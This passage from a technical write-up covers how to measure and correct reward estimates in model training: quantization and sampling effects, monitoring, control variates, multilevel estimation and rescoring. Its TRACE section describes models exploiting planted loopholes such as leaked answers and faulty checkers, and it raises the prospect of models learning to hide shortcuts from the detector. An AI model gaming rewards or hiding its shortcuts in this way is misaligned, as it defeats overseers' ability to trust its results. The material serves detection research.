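| Both fall | A biased or unstable update |
| The mean gap stays steady, but the rank correlation falls | The estimate is getting worse at choosing between outputs |

A steady mean gap can hide opposite changes on different prompts. If the gap rises by 0.2 on half the prompts and falls by 0.2 on the other half, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation usually grows. The gap is therefore worth plotting separately for different kinds of prompts.

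The rank correlation is very noisy for a single prompt. With eight seeds and no real relationship, it has a standard deviation of about 0.38, but averaging over 100 prompts reduces this to about 0.04. The correlation can also fall without the estimate becoming less accurate. If training makes the outputs more alike and halves the spread in quality, the correlation of 0.71 in the earlier best-of-100 example drops to 0.45, even though the errors are the same size. A developer should check the spread of the deployed outputs' scores before concluding that the estimate has become less accurate.

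None of these measurements can detect reward error, because the same rule scores both outputs. Detecting it requires checking at least a sample of deployed outputs with human ratings, as in the evaluation on FLUX, or with an independent scoring rule.

### Testing the configuration that users get

A paired check should generate the deployed output with all the same settings and processing as a user's output, including the numerical precision, number of steps, sampling temperature, length limit, treatment of the history, and any filtering or other post-processing.

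Kaplan's results show how much precision can matter. Reducing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from 16 bits to 4 changed its average rating by only 0.01 points on 220 prompts. Reducing them to 3 bits lowered it by 0.70 points. The 3-bit drop was 0.09 points on simple arithmetic and 1.11 on harder mathematics and programming, so a test on arithmetic alone would have missed most of the damage. The same 3-bit method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average rating by 1.84 points.

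Sampling settings also matter. Two methods that skip the model's later layers lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in Kaplan's measurements, which always used the most likely token. The losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points with random sampling and a set of prompts that included harder problems. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

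For the same reason, if the service uses 50 steps, the reward curves that Liang and colleagues recorded while training LeapAlign on 25-step pictures can't replace measurements at 50 steps.

### Cheap warning signs

Full outputs take a lot of compute to generate, so developers often monitor something that takes less between checks. In the adversarial training collapse that Pan recorded, the once-per-epoch checks were too infrequent and the three-step attack was too weak a probe. A check every 100 batches would have fallen inside the 200-to-300-batch warning window at least twice. Developers can test whether a probe is strong enough by trying it on a model with known damage, as Kaplan does with the layer-skipping settings.

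Monitoring can also fail because it uses the wrong text. Li and colleagues used text from the stale sampler to measure how far their models had diverged from ordinary training. In two runs that collapsed, this divergence was no larger than that between two ordinary runs. But when the trained models wrote their own responses, about 90% of their divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapses. Generating a few hundred responses with the current weights would therefore have exposed the failure, which could not be detected from the sampler's text, however much was used.

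Similarity to the original model is also a poor measure of quality. In Kaplan's tests, the 3-bit model's token probabilities differed more from the original's in English prose than on hard problems, but its ratings fell less in prose, where a different word is often harmless. Perplexity can also be misleading. One response that degenerated into a loop had a perplexity of 1.15, lower than the 1.24 of the normal response.

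Some warning signs detect change without showing whether it is harmful. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small experiment that used an older policy's games to estimate how well new policies would play. The effective sample size was zero for every tested policy that exploited a flawed score, but it was only 0.03 for a policy that had really improved. None of six log-based measures passed a test for distinguishing exploitation from a harmless change of similar size. A low effective sample size is a good reason to run a full check, but not to discard the model.

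### TRACE

Draft answers can help detect reward error. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, reason that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), cuts a model's reasoning at several points and scores the draft answer at each cut with the reward used in training. For mathematics, it samples five drafts per cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept.

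With equally spaced cuts, the area is roughly the average of the rewards. An invented example shows the difference:

| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Model copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

On a hard problem, early drafts should score well below the final answer, so the gap should be clearly negative. TRACE treats a gap near zero from the start as a warning sign, because the model apparently didn't need its reasoning. TRACE flags a response that scores above the model's average before reinforcement learning.

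The researchers trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution that the model was told not to use, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". To identify actual cheating, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or removed the fault from the checker, then tested whether the model still succeeded.

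TRACE was compared with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cheating responses caught. For a model with 3 billion weights and a leaked answer, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the larger model about 0.7. In programming, TRACE reached 0.6 and the larger model stayed below 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the training problems included leaked answers.

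These figures may not carry over to a service where cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of cheating responses and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. If half of all responses involve cheating, F1 is 0.8 and four alarms in five are correct. If one response in 100 involves cheating, only about one alarm in 26 is correct.

False alarms are most likely when the model can answer early without exploiting a loophole. It may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, or keep writing after it has solved an easy problem. Training that rewards early correct drafts, as MRT does, could also raise the TRACE score of reasoning that exploits no loophole. To correct for unnecessary reasoning, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the trained and initial models on questions without loopholes.

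TRACE can miss cheating too. If the initial model already exploits a loophole, the threshold starts too high. TRACE also can't assess responses without reasoning, and one small programming model learned to produce these. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hide the shortcut until the end, but they haven't tested this.

They also used TRACE to look for a loophole without labelled examples. A program split the responses into two groups by TRACE score, and a language model compared the groups and identified the leaked problem number. However, they had told the model that cheating cases typically had hints at the start of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can find unknown loopholes.

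### Correcting an average

Once a developer has some pairs, they can also correct the average score of a much larger set of estimates. Suppose there are N estimates and a random n of them have matching deployed outputs. The control-variate estimate of J is

J̃ = mean of R(y) over the n pairs + β · [mean of R(ŷ) over all N − mean of R(ŷ) over the n pairs]

The bracket shows whether the n pairs happened to have unusually high or low estimates, and β sets how strongly to adjust for that. The best β is ρσ_y/σ_ŷ, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and σ_y and σ_ŷ are their standard deviations.

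For example, 1,000 previews score 6.80 on average. The developer finishes 50 of them at random. Those 50 previews average 7.00, and the finished pictures average 6.20. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and ρ is 0.8, β is also 0.8, and the corrected average is

6.20 + 0.8 × (6.80 − 7.00) = 6.04

The variance of the corrected average is

σ_y² · [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

The combined method has a standard error of 0.089, compared with 0.141 for the 50 finished pictures alone. Matching that precision without previews would take about 128 finished pictures. If a preview takes a fiftieth as much compute as a finished picture, the combined method takes about as much compute as 70 finished pictures. If a preview takes a twelfth as much, the combined method saves no compute.

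The developer has to choose the n outputs at random. Finishing only the most promising previews would bias the correction, because those are the most likely to have scored too high.

### Correcting the gradient

Correcting the average score can leave the direction of training unchanged. Suppose a paired check finds a gap of 0.8 and the developer subtracts 0.8 from every estimate. The average is now right for the current weights, but subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient. In the earlier example with ∇J = (1, 0) and ∇Δ = (−2, 3), training would still follow (−1, 3). The check measures Δ at one setting of the weights, whereas the gradient depends on how Δ changes with the weights.

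To correct the direction, the developer needs to apply the control variate to the gradients themselves. With β = 1, the update is

average gradient from many estimates + average of (deployed gradient − estimate gradient) over a few pairs

In the example, this gives (−1, 3) + (2, −3) = (1, 0) on average. Unlike mixing in a share of deployed outputs, this removes all of ∇Δ on average no matter how few pairs there are, though having fewer pairs makes the update noisier.

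*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train simulated robots with an accurate simulator and a less accurate one that needs less compute. To make the two gradients similar, each pair of rollouts starts from the same state and uses the same random numbers to choose actions. Any fixed coefficient gives the right gradient on average. If the average for the less accurate simulator is known exactly, the best coefficient multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two gradients. One accurate rollout is then worth about five without the method if the correlation is 0.9, but only 1.3 if it is 0.5.

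One method trains on data from both a cheap simulator and an accurate one. Under standard assumptions, it provably approaches a point where the gradient in the accurate simulator is zero, even if the cheap simulator is very different. In tests with 20 random seeds per setting, it was the only method using cheap data that consistently beat training on accurate data alone when the simulators differed mildly or moderately. It could also work when the cheap simulator's rewards had the opposite sign, because a negative correlation is as informative as a positive one.

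Training on deployed outputs requires new outputs and their gradients at every update, and backpropagation through a full image generation may not fit in memory. LeapAlign's shortcut uses less memory but introduces error into the gradient, which its path-distance weights reduce but don't eliminate.

### Several levels and random stopping

A developer can often make estimates at several costs, such as pictures from one, five and 50 steps. The multilevel method writes the average score of the 50-step picture, R₅₀, as a sum:

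E[R₅₀] = E[R₁] + E[R₅ − R₁] + E[R₅₀ − R₅]

Each difference comes from pairs with the same prompt and seed. The later differences usually vary less, so they need fewer samples. For a fixed total amount of compute, the best number of samples for each term is proportional to √(variance / compute per sample).

Suppose the variances of the three terms are 1, 0.25 and 0.04, and the finished pictures' scores also have a variance of 1. Counting only runs of the network, a standard error of 0.05 requires:

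| Method | Samples | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Finished pictures only | 400 | 20,000 |
| One and 50 steps | About 1,940 previews and 150 pairs | 9,400 |
| One, five and 50 steps | About 1,480 previews, 300 pairs and 40 pairs | 5,500 |

The middle row assumes the two differences are uncorrelated. Adding levels saves little if the pictures made with less compute don't resemble those made with more, because the differences then vary almost as much as the scores.

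Randomized truncation removes the bias from stopping rollouts early. Instead of always stopping at the same point, the program decides at random whether to continue. It then divides each later contribution by the probability of having reached it:

estimate = D₀ + D₁/P₁ + D₂/P₂ + …, up to the stopping point

Here D₀ is the initial score, Dₖ is the change in score at stage k, and Pₖ is the probability of reaching that stage. Suppose a rollout's score goes from 4 to 6 to 7, and the program continues with probability ½ each time. It returns 4 half the time, 4 + 2/½ = 8 a quarter of the time, and 4 + 2/½ + 1/¼ = 12 a quarter of the time. The average is 7, the score of the full rollout.

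On average the program runs 1.75 stages instead of three, but the result has a standard deviation of 3.3. Rare late events make the standard deviation much larger. If a rollout has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a final penalty of 1,000 points, the program subtracts 10,000 points in one run out of ten and nothing in the others. The method works best when late stages take a lot of computation but change the score little. An ordinary token limit isn't an example of this method, because responses that need more tokens have no chance of reaching the end.

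Both methods can correct gradients as well as averages if the program applies them to the gradient of each term. For randomized truncation, the stopping probabilities must not depend on the weights.

### Rescoring finalists

To choose the best candidate, a developer can score every candidate's estimate, finish the top few, and pick the one whose finished output scores best. This doesn't require an accurate average.

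In the earlier best-of-100 example, where the estimates have an error of standard deviation 1, finishing and rescoring the ten outputs with the highest estimates raises the winner's average quality from 1.77 to about 2.4, close to the 2.51 from finishing all 100. This requires 100 estimates and ten full generations.

Rescoring helps even more when errors are rare but large. In the example where one estimate in 100 was 10 points too high, the ten finalists include the candidate with the faulty estimate and almost always the best candidate too, so the winner's average quality rises from 1.09 to about 2.5. With 1,000 candidates, though, at least ten estimates are faulty more than half the time, and the candidates with those estimates can fill all ten places. The number of finalists should therefore be well above the expected number of large errors.

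Rescoring can't repair a model that has already exploited the gap, because all of its candidates may be poor. If the finalists are versions of a model, each score is an average over a limited set of prompts, so the winner's score is still likely to be too high. In the Wordle experiment, one policy met the criteria for exploiting the flawed score but didn't meet them when the author repeated the test, so the author withdrew the result and attributed it to the winner's curse. A developer should measure the final winner again on prompts and seeds not used to choose it.
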